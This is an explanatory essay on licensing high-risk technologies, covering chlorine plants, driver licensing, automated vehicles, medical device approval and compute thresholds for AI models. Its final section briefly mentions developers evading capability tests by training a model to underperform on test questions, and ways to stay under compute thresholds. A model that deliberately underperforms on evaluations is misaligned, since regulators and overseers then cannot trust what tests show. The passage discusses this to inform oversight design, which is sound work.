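# Designing licences for high-risk technologies: safety assurance, approval times and compliance costs

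## What a licence is and when to require one

A licence is permission from a public authority to do something that would be unlawful without it. Governments license drivers, pilots, medicines, nuclear reactors and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and in 2026 some began to hold back releases of advanced AI models. Licensing is usually called approval regulation when it covers a product, the developer must produce the evidence, and the regulator can refuse release. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues for regulating AI this way, based on the American systems for aircraft certification, drug approval and nuclear licensing.

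*The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) gives a more exact legal definition of a permit, with six elements. A statute must provide for the permit, an administrative agency must grant it, the agency must have discretion, and courts must be able to review the agency's actions. The agency must also actually give permission, and the statute must otherwise prohibit the act. Anything with all six elements is a permit, whatever it is called. Permits fall between exemption, where nobody needs permission, and prohibition, where nobody can get it.

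### One plant, five ways to control it

Suppose a firm wants to make and store chlorine beside a town. Water companies need chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but the gas is poisonous, and a ruptured tank could kill many people if the wind blew towards the town.

Registration is the lightest control. The firm tells an authority where the plant is and how much chlorine it holds, and the authority has no power to refuse. This still helps because the fire brigade then knows what is in the tanks. A mandatory standard goes further by requiring every tank above a certain size to have, say, a second containment wall. The firm can open without asking anyone, but it breaks the law if the wall is missing. Under inspection, officials visit to check for the wall, and they fine the firm or close the plant if it isn't there. Under liability, the state need not require a wall, but if gas escapes, the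 firm pays damages to victims who sue.

When a plant needs a licence, it stays shut by default until the authority has examined the evidence and agreed to let it open. The applicant has to show that the plant is safe enough, rather than an inspector having to find a fault. Most licensed plants also face standards, inspections and lawsuits, so the licence adds to these controls rather than replacing them.

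Official terms are less consistent than this. The US Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies, counts registration as a form of "license". The IAEA (the International Atomic Energy Agency) also treats registration as a kind of authorisation in its glossary, and uses "notification" for merely telling the regulator. Because the terms vary, the feature to check in any scheme is whether the authority can refuse permission. Biber and Ruhl also describe an intermediate form, the notice-of-intent system, in which the applicant gives notice and may go ahead unless the agency intervenes.

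*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes introducing licensing in stages for frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time). Developers would at first only notify the government of a planned training run. Later they might have to submit a risk assessment. Eventually they might need approval before they start, and only this last requirement would be a licence.

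### The parts of a licensing regime

Every licensing regime has a scope, an application, evidence, a decision, conditions, monitoring and a way to withdraw the licence. Nuclear licensing is unusually well documented, and most of it also applies to a chlorine plant.

A licensing rule's scope determines who has to apply. For example, it might cover plants that store more than 50 tonnes of a chemical but exempt a swimming pool that keeps two drums of it. Under the IAEA's *Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations* (2025), a draft guide for regulators, a nuclear facility needs authorisation unless the rules explicitly exempt it or a notification process covers it. The application names the organisation and describes the plant. For unfamiliar designs, the guide recommends talks before the formal application so that the regulator can give early feedback without committing itself.

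The applicant must demonstrate safety, often through a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the chlorine plant, that would include tank tests, wind studies and an account of what happens if a valve sticks. The regulator can approve the application, reject it or approve it with conditions, and can make the decision in stages. Nuclear regulators, for example, use "hold points", such as the first pouring of concrete, at which work stops until they agree that it can continue.

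Conditions are legally binding obligations specific to the licence, such as a ceiling on the tonnage, a maintenance schedule or an emergency plan. Monitoring is how the regulator checks that the firm meets them. Withdrawal covers suspension, revocation and expiry. Designers can easily miss that the chlorine is still there after the licence is withdrawn. The IAEA guide addresses the nuclear equivalent of this problem by keeping the operator responsible for safety after the licence has lapsed, unless the regulator specifies otherwise.

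### When liability is not enough

Licensing costs money, and an alternative is to let people build what they like and make them pay for any damage. The standard treatment of this choice is *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. Shavell argues that the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

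Firms often know more about their own risks than a regulator does, which favours liability. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), each firm knows how much harm it could do, while the regulator knows only the distribution across all firms. The regulator therefore has to set one standard for everybody, which is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Under liability, each firm acts on what it knows about itself. Shavell gives the example of a tree in a back garden, where no authority could know the odds of it hitting the neighbour's garage. But where it takes specialist knowledge to recognise a danger, the regulator may know more than the firms, and firms that underestimate the risk will take too little care no matter how willing the courts are to punish them.

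Ability to pay is where liability breaks down for very large harms. Write *x* for what the firm spends on care, *p(x)* for the probability of an accident given that spending, and *h* for the harm. Society wants the *x* that makes this total smallest:

*x + p(x)·h*

The firm faces a different sum. If *y* is what the firm owns and *q* is the chance that its victims sue successfully, it minimises

*x + p(x)·q·min{h, y}*

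because no court can collect more than the firm has.

Suppose the chlorine firm is worth $100 million and a full release would do $10 billion of harm. Without a second wall, the chance of a release over the plant's life is 1 in 100. A wall costing $20 million cuts that to 1 in 1,000. This reduces the expected harm to society from $100 million to $10 million, so the wall is worth building. But the firm can lose at most the $100 million it is worth. Even if a lawsuit is certain, the wall reduces its expected payout only from $1 million to $100,000, and it won't spend $20 million to save $900,000. If victims sue only half the time, the saving drops to $450,000. For the wall to pay for itself, the firm would need assets of about $2.2 billion if a lawsuit were certain, or about $4.4 billion if the chance of one were a half.

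That calculation uses strict liability, under which the firm pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care. Shavell's survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005) explains that a negligence rule encourages care better when a firm's assets fall slightly short of the harm. Here the firm still wouldn't build the wall, because escaping liability altogether would save it only $1 million in expectation. Higher damages can make up for injurers who sometimes escape a lawsuit, but they wouldn't help here because a bankrupt firm cannot pay the extra.

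This does not prove that a licence is the right remedy, and Shavell considers several others. Compulsory insurance can work if insurers can check whether the firm has built the wall and set the premium accordingly; if they can't, it may weaken care further. A minimum-asset rule keeps out firms that cannot pay, including some whose plants would do more good than harm. A tax equal to expected harm looks effective here, because the firm would owe $100 million without the wall and $10 million with it, and so would build it. But the state must know the accident probabilities to set the tax, and for a new technology nobody may know them.

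The chance of a lawsuit matters separately from a firm's ability to pay damages. Shavell points to harm that is hard to trace, appears years later, or is spread so thinly that no single victim finds it worth suing. A slow leak that raises the rate of lung disease across a county has all three features, while a burst chlorine tank has none.

Liability is usually cheaper to run than licensing, because courts act only after someone gets hurt, while a regulator has to check safe plants as well as dangerous ones.

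Society can also use both systems together. Shavell gives an example where the possible harm ranges evenly from $10,000 to $100,000. The best single standard, used alone, requires $86.12 of care from each party. If parties have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of facing suit, liability alone beats that standard, and the best combination pairs liability with a looser standard of $70. If they have $60,000 and a 50% chance, the standard beats liability alone, and the best combination keeps the standard at $86.12, with liability adding nothing. Liability is weaker still for the chlorine firm, whose assets would cover one hundredth of the harm, so society has to rely almost entirely on rules to make it take care.

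"Regulation" in Shavell's model is a standard that firms must meet to operate. The model does not require anyone to check each firm in advance, and Shavell notes that imperfect enforcement would not essentially change the analysis. His argument therefore supports requiring a safety measure, such as a wall, but does not go as far as requiring a licence.

The case for the extra step depends on information and timing. Shavell's regulator must set a uniform standard because it cannot tell how dangerous each firm is, and a case-by-case application is a way to find out. Biber and Ruhl think such applications are justified when the possible harm is high and varies a lot between cases. When both the harm and the variation are low, they prefer a general permit, which allows a whole class of activity until the agency withdraws permission. A general permit, or simply a standard, would suit a hundred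 identical tanks in open country. An individual licence makes more sense for a novel design upwind of a town, partly because no good standard for it may exist yet, and partly because under a standard alone the regulator might learn of a missing wall only after an accident.

Shavell tentatively suggested that the actual division of labour between courts and regulators broadly followed his four factors. He acknowledged that interest groups also shape what governments do.

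### Accidents and attacks

The discussion so far has assumed that the chlorine escapes by accident, but someone could also steal it or blow up the tank on purpose. Regulators usually treat accidents as a matter of safety and deliberate acts as a matter of security, though the IAEA acknowledges that there is no exact line between the two. It uses "security" for intentional acts and "safety" for harmful consequences, whatever their cause.

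The distinction matters because the evidence differs. Engineers can estimate how often valves fail by counting past failures, but according to the IAEA glossary, security likelihoods are very unlikely to be quantifiable because they usually depend on human decisions and not on random processes. For example, a thief who reads that the north fence is strong will try the south one. This makes the *p(x)* in the calculation above less reliable. Security is also a reason to publish less, since publishing a safety case lets outsiders find mistakes in it, but publishing the guard rota helps attackers. Liability is weaker too, because the obvious person to sue is the thief, who probably has no money.

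A wall that contains leaks does not prevent the theft of a tanker. If a licence is meant to cover both risks, regulators must require evidence on each, but they should not expect the evidence on theft to include a failure rate.

### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator makes a false approval when it licenses a plant that is too dangerous, and a false refusal when it turns down or delays one that was safe enough. Both can kill people. If the plant makes chlorine, for example, a false approval can lead to a burst tank, and a false refusal can leave towns that need the chlorine drinking badly treated water for longer, which makes some people ill.

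A regulator is likely to get far more blame for a tank that bursts at a plant it licensed than for illnesses the plant would have prevented if it had opened two years sooner. Reporters can film the burst tank, name the dead and find the official's signature on the licence. Nobody can identify the people who fell ill because of the delay, and those people don't know it themselves.

Regulators are also more likely to discover a mistaken approval, which eventually shows up in the plant's operating record, than a mistaken refusal, which leaves no record because the plant never opens. An official who wants to avoid trouble therefore has good reason to ask for another study before approving a plant.

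This is an inference from incentives, which can also push the other way. The chlorine firm knows it is waiting, and if its customers are well organised, it can make the delay politically painful for a minister. Still, blame is a poor guide to how much evidence to demand. That should depend on how large and how likely each of the two losses is.

### The case against licensing

Delay is the most direct objection to licensing, because every applicant waits, including the careful ones. The wall discussed earlier brings society a net gain of $70 million. If the plant would provide $35 million a year of benefit beyond its costs, a two-year review cancels that entire gain, even if the firm would have skipped the wall without the review. If the firm had planned to build the wall anyway, the delay brings no benefit.

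Another risk is regulatory capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. In the classic account, published in 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that industries acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Licensing looks especially exposed because the regulator depends on the industry for data and often for experienced staff, and because firms that already hold licences gain a lot from keeping competitors out. Capture can produce both kinds of error at once. A captured chlorine regulator, for example, might approve an incumbent's ageing tanks while finding endless faults in a newcomer's design.

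A licensing regime can also weaken without anyone capturing it. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an AI vendor that controls much of the evidence about its own product. The vendor meets the visible requirement exactly but does less to reduce harm than it should. In the paper's worked example, where customers find it hard to switch and there is no independent audit, the vendor's harm-reducing effort is 0.23, compared with a best level of 0.60. These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for any real company.

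The last general objection is that licences keep new firms out. Much of the cost of an application is fixed, because firms of any size have to find out which permits apply, fill in the forms and assemble the data. A $2 million application is 0.2% of annual sales for a firm that sells $1 billion of chlorine a year, and 20% for one that sells $10 million. Biber and Ruhl add that an incumbent's renewal is usually cheaper than its first application, because it has already collected most of the information and learned how the process works. General permits lower these fixed costs without necessarily loosening the underlying safety rules. But they do so largely by requiring less information, so the regulator will know less about any plant that differs from the rest.

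## Choosing what to license: the driver, the operator, the site or the product

A licence can attach to a person, a company, a place or a product. The choice hardly mattered for the chlorine plant, because one firm ran one plant on one site. It matters more in road traffic, where millions of people drive cars that others built, and governments regulate each part of the problem separately.

### How the law divides up road safety

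Suppose a car hits a cyclist on a wet night. The driver may never have learned how long a car takes to stop in the rain, the brakes may have failed, or the driver may have known how to drive but been looking at a phone. Whatever the cause, the driver may be unable to pay for the cyclist's care.

The driving test is meant to screen out people who have not learned to drive. In Britain an examiner watches the candidate drive for about 40 minutes, and the licence then covers almost any ordinary car on any public road.

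Type approval covers a car's brakes. A manufacturer submits a design for testing, and the approval applies to every car it builds to that design, so individual cars don't need crash tests. But parts wear out, so Britain also requires an annual inspection once a car is three years old.

Neither licence does much to stop drivers using their phones, since almost anyone can ignore a phone during a 40-minute test with an examiner present. Traffic rules ban phone use at the wheel, and penalty points distinguish a driver who breaks the rules once from one who does it every month. A British driver who collects 12 points within three years usually loses the right to drive for at least six months.

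Compulsory insurance pays for the cyclist's care, which solves much of the ability-to-pay problem that Shavell found with liability. Insurers can charge riskier drivers higher premiums because they have records of many crashes.

Only the driving test and type approval lead to a licence in the sense used here. They suit problems that someone can detect before the journey begins. A harder driving test would not fix worn brakes, and it probably wouldn't stop many people from texting while driving.

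### Letting new drivers start slowly

An ordinary driving licence gives a beginner full rights as soon as they pass the test. Under graduated driver licensing, a learner must first drive with a supervising adult for some months, then may drive alone but not late at night or with a car full of friends, and only later gets a full licence.

*Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* (Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling, 2011) reviewed 34 studies for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health evidence. The studies covered 21 programmes in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Australia, and some pooled data from more than 40 American states. They compared whole populations before and after a law changed, or places with and without the law, and none was a randomised trial.

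The reviewers illustrate their method with Nova Scotia. From the year before the programme began to the year after, crashes among 16-year-olds fell by 34%, from 387 to 256 per 10,000 people. But crashes among people aged 25 and over also fell, by 13%, so something else was probably making the roads safer. Subtracting the 13% from the 34% leaves 21 percentage points that the programme might explain.

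Among studies that allowed this kind of adjustment, crashes among 16-year-olds fell by a median of 11% in the first year and 15.5% after that, with the later reductions ranging from 8% to 27%. (The review's abstract gives 15.5% as the first-year figure, but its detailed results place it after the first year.) Injury crashes fell by a median of 21% after the first year. The effects were smaller for teenagers as a whole.

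Part of the effect may come from fewer teenagers driving. Four studies measured crashes both per head of population and per licensed driver, and the falls were consistently smaller per licensed driver. Keeping 16-year-olds off the road prevents crashes, but it doesn't show that they have become better drivers. Russell and colleagues also warn that teenagers often rush to get licences just before a programme starts, which can distort studies with a short follow-up.

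Delay raises the question of what happens when these teenagers get older. Masten (2011) studied this in a doctoral dissertation, *National Study of Teen Driver Licensing Systems*, using data on every fatal crash in the United States from 1986 to 2007. Masten published the main results with Robert Foss and Stephen Marshall in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. For each age from 16 to 19, they had 4,488 observations, one for each state (plus Washington, DC) in each quarter of a year. They compared periods with graduated licensing to periods with none of its main elements. They adjusted for unemployment, fuel use, each state's long-term trend, adult crash rates, and laws on speed, seat belts and drink-driving.

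The results for programmes that restricted both night driving and passengers were as follows.

| Age of driver | Change in fatal-crash rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | −26% | −35% to −16% |
| 17 | −9% | −17% to +1% |
| 18 | +12% | +1% to +23% |
| 19 | +5% | −2% to +13% |
| 16–19 combined | −3% | −8% to +3% |

Masten estimates that from 1996 to 2007, graduated licensing was associated with 1,780 fewer drivers aged 16 and 17 in fatal crashes but 1,343 more aged 18 and 19, a net reduction of 437. However, this calculation uses the best estimate for each age whether or not it is statistically reliable, and the combined estimate in the table is compatible with no net benefit. The evidence is much stronger for the fall at age 16 than for a net reduction across all teenagers.

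The rise at 18 has at least two plausible explanations. In most states the rules stop at that age, so some teenagers may wait until then and start driving with full rights and no practice. This fits California, where fewer people got licences at 16 and 17 after the programme began, and more got them at 18 and 19. National licensing records are too unreliable to check whether the same happened in other states. Alternatively, teenagers who entered the programme may have driven less under its restrictions, and so reached 18 with less experience.

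If teenagers are putting off getting a licence until they are too old for the rules to apply, a state could extend the rules to new drivers of every age, as Ontario does. This would help less if the problem is that restricted drivers get too little practice.

Studies that stop at age 17 miss this problem. *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* (McCartt et al., 2010) found that laws rated "good" were associated with 30% fewer fatal crashes at ages 15 to 17 than laws rated "poor". *Graduated drivers licensing programs reduce fatal teen crashes* (2011), a press release from the US National Institutes of Health, gives a reduction of 8% to 14% at ages 16 and 17. Both figures could be right for those ages and still overstate the benefit to teenagers as a whole.

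The dissertation also compared the parts of these programmes. A compulsory learner period of 9 to 12 months was associated with 12% fewer fatal crashes across ages 16 to 19. Requiring 50 to 60 hours of supervised practice was associated with 11% more fatal crashes. The requirement probably did not cause the increase, but the result gives no sign that it helps. Masten suggests that parents may give their children as much practice as they think necessary, whatever the official number. The licensing office can enforce a waiting period by refusing to issue the next licence, but it has to rely on families to report practice hours truthfully. Licence conditions in other fields are likely to have the same weakness when the regulator cannot check whether they are met.

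### How far the driving analogy goes

Driving is unusually easy to license. The test is cheap and nearly the same for everyone. The harm one driver can do is limited, and even deliberate attacks with lorries have killed dozens of people rather than thousands. Regulators also have crash records from millions of drivers. In American states without graduated licensing, about 47 of every 100,000 people aged 16 to 19 were drivers in a fatal crash each year. There are enough of these crashes to study, but not enough to settle whether graduated licensing saves teenagers' lives overall.

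None of this holds for a nuclear reactor. Each review is long and expensive, partly because a design that is safe inland may not survive a tsunami. One accident can force a whole region to evacuate. Power stations have had too few meltdowns to show that a new design is twice as safe as an old one, so the regulator has to rely on engineering analysis instead of an accident rate. But a reactor stays where it is, so inspectors can visit it and order the operator to shut it down. It therefore makes sense to license the site and the company that runs it. The United States also licenses the people who work a reactor's controls, which is the closest nuclear equivalent of a driving licence.

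A pathogen laboratory stays in one place too, but its pathogens can escape and multiply. In 2004 the SARS virus escaped from a laboratory in Beijing and killed the mother of an infected researcher. Closing a laboratory doesn't stop a virus that is already spreading outside it. The work also changes between projects, so a building that is safe enough for one experiment may not be for another. Good accident statistics would help, but laboratories have nothing like a national crash database.

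AI models share some of the features that make driving easy to license. A regulator could give every model the same test, which would cost little compared with reviewing a reactor. A popular model also builds up a record of ordinary mistakes much faster than any human driver could.

The analogy between a driver and an AI model is limited because a model can be copied. If a model misjudges cyclists, every car that runs it has the same fault, whereas a driver who misjudges them is dangerous in only one car. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run it), other people can keep their copies after the developer loses its licence. A long record of small mistakes is also weak evidence about a rare catastrophe, such as a model helping someone to build a weapon. The analogy therefore supports testing a model before release, but it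 gives no reason to expect a short test and a fine for bad behaviour to be enough.

### When nobody is driving

An automated car has no human driver to test, so the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* splits the driver's responsibilities among companies and, in some cars, a human user.

The car still needs type approval, which certifies that it meets technical standards, according to Shoosmiths' *Steering the future*. It also needs authorisation to drive itself legally. According to Carrilho's *UK Automated Vehicles Act*, each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that answers for how the car drives, so the government can pursue that company if the software keeps running red lights.

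Some cars will drive themselves only part of the time. The person inside is then a "user-in-charge", who need not drive while the automated feature is on but must take over when the car issues a "transition demand". The Act protects this person from criminal liability for much of what the car does. For part of that protection, the user only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and prosecutors must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

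For journeys with no such person, section 12 of the Act lets the government license "no-user-in-charge operators", such as robotaxi companies. An operator licence is useful for problems that good driving software does not solve, such as a dirty sensor or a passenger who has a heart attack.

Splitting responsibility this way is dangerous if people misunderstand their own part. Someone who thinks a driver-assistance system is fully self-driving may stop watching the road. Britain has therefore made marketing rules that distinguish between the two kinds of system. The rules will take effect on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*.

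Much of the British system was still unfinished in late 2026. The government's *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* gives 2027 as the target for implementing the Act. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) reports that a consultation on the safety principles that will help set the threshold for authorisation closed on 9 September 2026.

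Permits for automated passenger services became available on 15 May 2026, but Uber and the British company Wayve used ordinary private-hire licences when they began carrying paying passengers in London that September. At that point, no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the new permit process. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that the private-hire route requires a licensed human in the driver's seat, who stays legally responsible for the whole journey. The older licences let the companies start sooner, but they had to keep the driver.

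London also shows why approving a product may not settle whether it is safe in a particular place. The national government grants the passenger permits, but it needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) argues that the city should have the licensing power. The committee doubted that safety results from American cities would apply to London's streets, and it heard evidence of driverless cars hesitating and obstructing emergency services.

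California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues companies permits to test and deploy automated vehicles, and a separate commission decides whether those companies may charge passengers. In November 2026 the department barred Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, from the state's freeways. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard", according to Kelety (2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the order came after robotaxis had driven through construction zones.

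In this respect, licensing a fleet is easier than licensing people. If thousands of human drivers had a habit of driving into roadworks, the department would have to find and disqualify them one at a time. One company controlled all the cars, so a single order could cover them all. The order was also limited to freeways, where the problem had appeared.

The department licenses heavy vehicles separately. It issued its first permits to test automated trucks to the companies Aurora and Kodiak in August 2026. Days earlier, the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, had sued to have the rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

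### Licensing a medical AI, or the people who build it

Medicine faces a similar choice. Doctors hold personal licences and regulators approve drugs as products, but an AI that diagnoses patients shares features with both. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) compares two American proposals from autumn 2026.

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, wrote a model bill for state legislatures. It would license companies as health care providers that treat patients through AI, in some cases with no human supervising each decision. A company would first receive a two-year provisional licence, then a full one when its performance matched that of a "reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state took longer than 90 days to decide on an application, the company would receive the provisional licence automatically.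 Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026.

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, instead proposed authorising an AI system for "a defined clinical capacity". An AI might, for example, get permission to renew prescriptions for blood-pressure tablets but not to diagnose chest pain. In a separate paper on liability, the AMA proposed holding developers responsible for what they build, health systems for how they use it, and doctors for the judgements they can meaningfully make.

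The case for licensing the company is that patients would know whom to sue. The bill recognises a provider–patient relationship, and a company can pay damages and lose its licence. The company could also improve its software without a new application for every task. But it is a poor substitute for a doctor in other respects. Nonalgorithmic points out that a licensing board can examine a doctor and ask for an explanation, whereas under the bill software would make the decision. The bill would also shield the company's medical director from automatic professional liability for what the software does.

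Licensing by function fits the risk better, because an AI that is good at renewing prescriptions may be bad at diagnosis. The Cicero bill would make it hard for a state to limit licences by function later, since any rule that materially restricted what an AI provider may do would need a two-thirds vote of an advisory board appointed by the governor. The provisional licence only weakly resembles graduated licensing for drivers. A new driver starts with easier journeys, while Nonalgorithmic describes a time limit on the provisional licence and no equivalent of the night curfew. The AMA's approach could be slow for a system that can do hundreds of things, because every new function needs more evidence and another decision.

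In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) proposes licensing individual AI engineers. They would have to complete training and demonstrate competence before building commercial AI products, and could lose their livelihoods if they fell below the profession's standards. Sharma's main example is the hundreds of AI tools that developers produced for COVID-19, some of them built, tested and deployed within four weeks. Later studies found basic errors in how developers had trained or tested the tools, and concluded that none was ready for patients.

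Licensing engineers might well have prevented some of those errors, because a competent engineer should know how to test a diagnostic tool. A licence would also give engineers a reason to refuse when an employer wants to release something too early. The case for licensing engineers is less convincing for frontier models, which large teams build. Even if every engineer did a competent job, the finished model could still have a dangerous ability that none of them intended. An AI regime that licensed engineers would therefore still have to test the models, just as medicine licenses doctors and still tests the drugs they prescribe.

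### Matching the licence to the risk

Most dangerous technologies need more than one of these licences because they can fail in more than one way. For instance, licensing the operator does little to protect against a hidden design flaw, and approving the design does not ensure that the product is maintained.

| What the authority licenses | Risk it suits | Examples | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Incompetence that training or a test can reveal | Drivers, reactor operators, Sharma's AI engineers | Faulty equipment, and competent people who behave badly |
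| An operator | Poor maintenance, supervision or emergency response | Robotaxi companies, the Cicero bill's AI providers | Flaws in a product that the operator did not design |
| A site | Harm that depends on the surroundings or on what the site contains | Reactors, pathogen laboratories, chlorine plants | Anything that leaves the site, such as a virus or a copied model |
| A product | Design flaws that every copy shares | Car designs, AI models | Misuse, wear and unfamiliar local conditions |
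| A function | Danger that varies with the task | Driving at night, the AMA's defined clinical capacities | Use outside the permitted task |

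## Deciding who needs a licence

A regulator that licenses chlorine plants or AI models needs a rule for deciding which ones are dangerous enough to include. The usual rule is a threshold, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes as a simple decision rule. The regulator measures some quantity, compares it with a set value, and gives closer scrutiny to anyone above it.

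The 50-tonne limit for chlorine requires a licence for a plant with 51 tonnes in the middle of a desert, where it would protect almost nobody, but not for a plant with 49 tonnes next to a school. Lowering the limit to 40 tonnes would cover the plant by the school, but also more plants in deserts. Danger depends on the wind, maintenance and the number of people nearby as well as the tonnage, but tonnage is easy to measure. The limit also gives firms a reason to store just under 50 tonnes, or to split one plant between two companies.

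### How the United States sorts medical devices

Under a 1976 American statute, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts each type of medical device into one of three classes according to how much control it needs, rather than using a single number.

Class I includes bandages and tongue depressors. Manufacturers must follow general rules, such as those on labelling, but most of these devices go on sale without review. Class II includes powered wheelchairs and infusion pumps, which may also have to meet special requirements such as performance standards. Class III includes pacemakers and replacement heart valves. These normally need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to provide evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective.

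Most class II devices take a shorter route called 510(k), after a section of the statute. The manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

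The FDA can refuse under either route, so both are licences in the sense used here, but a 510(k) review takes much less work. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court cited estimates that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing a premarket approval application and 20 reviewing a 510(k).

A new device with no predicate goes into class III automatically, even if it is fairly harmless. This protects against unfamiliar dangers but produces false refusals, so since 1997 manufacturers have been able to ask for a lower class through the De Novo procedure.

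### Chains of equivalence

The predicate may have reached the market because it resembled an earlier device, which resembled one before that. Suppose 2% of patients with a certain hip implant need it replaced within five years, and each new design fails 5% more often than the one before. The first new design raises the failure rate from 2% to 2.1%, a change no small study would detect. After 20 new designs the rate is 2% × 1.05²⁰, or about 5.3%, more than two and a half times the original rate, even though each design looked acceptable next to its predecessor. Comparing every design with a fixed reference would have shown the increase.

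Something like this may have happened with the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant made by DePuy. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the implant's predicates through 95 devices and more than five decades. The FDA cleared the implant without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after British registry data showed that about 13% of patients needed another operation within five years. The law also lets a manufacturer cite a predicate that is no longer sold, unless the FDA or a court forced it off the market.

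The FDA had rightly put metal-on-metal hips in class III, but for decades this had little effect because the statute allowed older types of class III device to keep using 510(k) until the FDA formally called for full applications. It didn't do so for these hips until 2016.

The main defence of 510(k) is that most new devices are small changes to old ones. If every improved catheter needed a clinical trial, manufacturers would make fewer improvements and patients would wait longer for them. The FDA can also demand clinical data in a 510(k) application when it thinks bench tests are not enough.

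Both sides have used recall statistics. Ralph Hall, a law professor, found that more than 99% of 510(k) submissions had not led to a recall of the most serious kind between 2005 and 2009. *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) found that 71% of the 113 most serious recalls in the same years involved devices cleared through 510(k), and 19% involved devices with premarket approval. These findings are compatible because the FDA clears thousands of devices a year through 510(k) and gives only a few dozen new premarket approvals, so the 71% doesn't show that a 510(k) device is riskier. Hall's figure is not very reassuring either, since a faulty implant can be on sale for years before anyone notices.

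In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, recommended replacing the route that clears medical devices based on their similarity to older ones. It argued that this similarity cannot establish safety, because the older device may never have had a safety review itself. It did not claim that the cleared devices were unsafe.

AI developers release new versions every few months, so regulators will be tempted to offer them a similar shortcut. The hip implants are a reason to measure each version against a fixed level of danger as well as against the previous version.

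### Counting operations

AI laws have mostly set their thresholds by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then evaluate the model and report serious incidents, but does not need permission to release it. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) counts about 20 models above the EU threshold at the end of 2024, and no known model above the American one.

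Developers can estimate compute before training starts, which is a practical advantage over most alternative measures. A regulator that wants to approve training runs in advance needs such a measure. Data centre operators may also be able to check a developer's figure. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, though the relationship is approximate.

Training compute is only an approximate measure of a model's capabilities. New evidence of this came in December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on how the company's models had improved over time (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new performance records. The former American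 threshold of 10²⁶ operations would therefore have missed most of a leading developer's models that year.

It might still have covered the most dangerous ones. Vladimir Nesov, replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, points out that "most" allows for exceptions, and guesses that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably did too, since Our World in Data reports an estimate of about 9.4 × 10²⁶ from the research group Epoch AI.

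Developers can also stay under a compute threshold deliberately. Pistillo and Villalobos describe several ways to do this:

- **Distillation** trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, which can cut the compute needed by up to about ten times. A model that would have taken 5 × 10²⁵ operations might then take 5 × 10²⁴, half the EU threshold.
- **Model expansion** enlarges a trained model instead of starting again, and saves 20% to 76%.
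- **Fine-tuning** gives a finished model further training. The American order did not make clear whether this counted towards the total. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend counting it once it exceeds 15% of the original compute.
- **Longer reasoning** moves compute from training to use. Spending 100 to 1,000 times more on each answer can replace about 99% of the training compute.

The last of these would be far too expensive for a free chatbot with millions of users, but it could suit someone, such as an attacker, who needs only a few very good answers. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) doubts that the EU's phrase about "cumulative" training compute can be read to cover it.

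### Measuring capability, size or use instead

Capability tests measure what regulators care about more directly than compute does. A regulator worried about cyberattacks can require a licence for models that are good at finding and exploiting software flaws, however little compute they used. But a model can't be tested until it exists, so this threshold suits a licence for release better than a licence for training. Developers can avoid it by testing half-heartedly or by training the model to do badly on the test questions. Independent testers make half-hearted testing harder to get away with, and secret questions make it harder to train a model to fail. The need for secrecy is one argument for a classified benchmark like the one the United States uses to decide which models its scheme covers.

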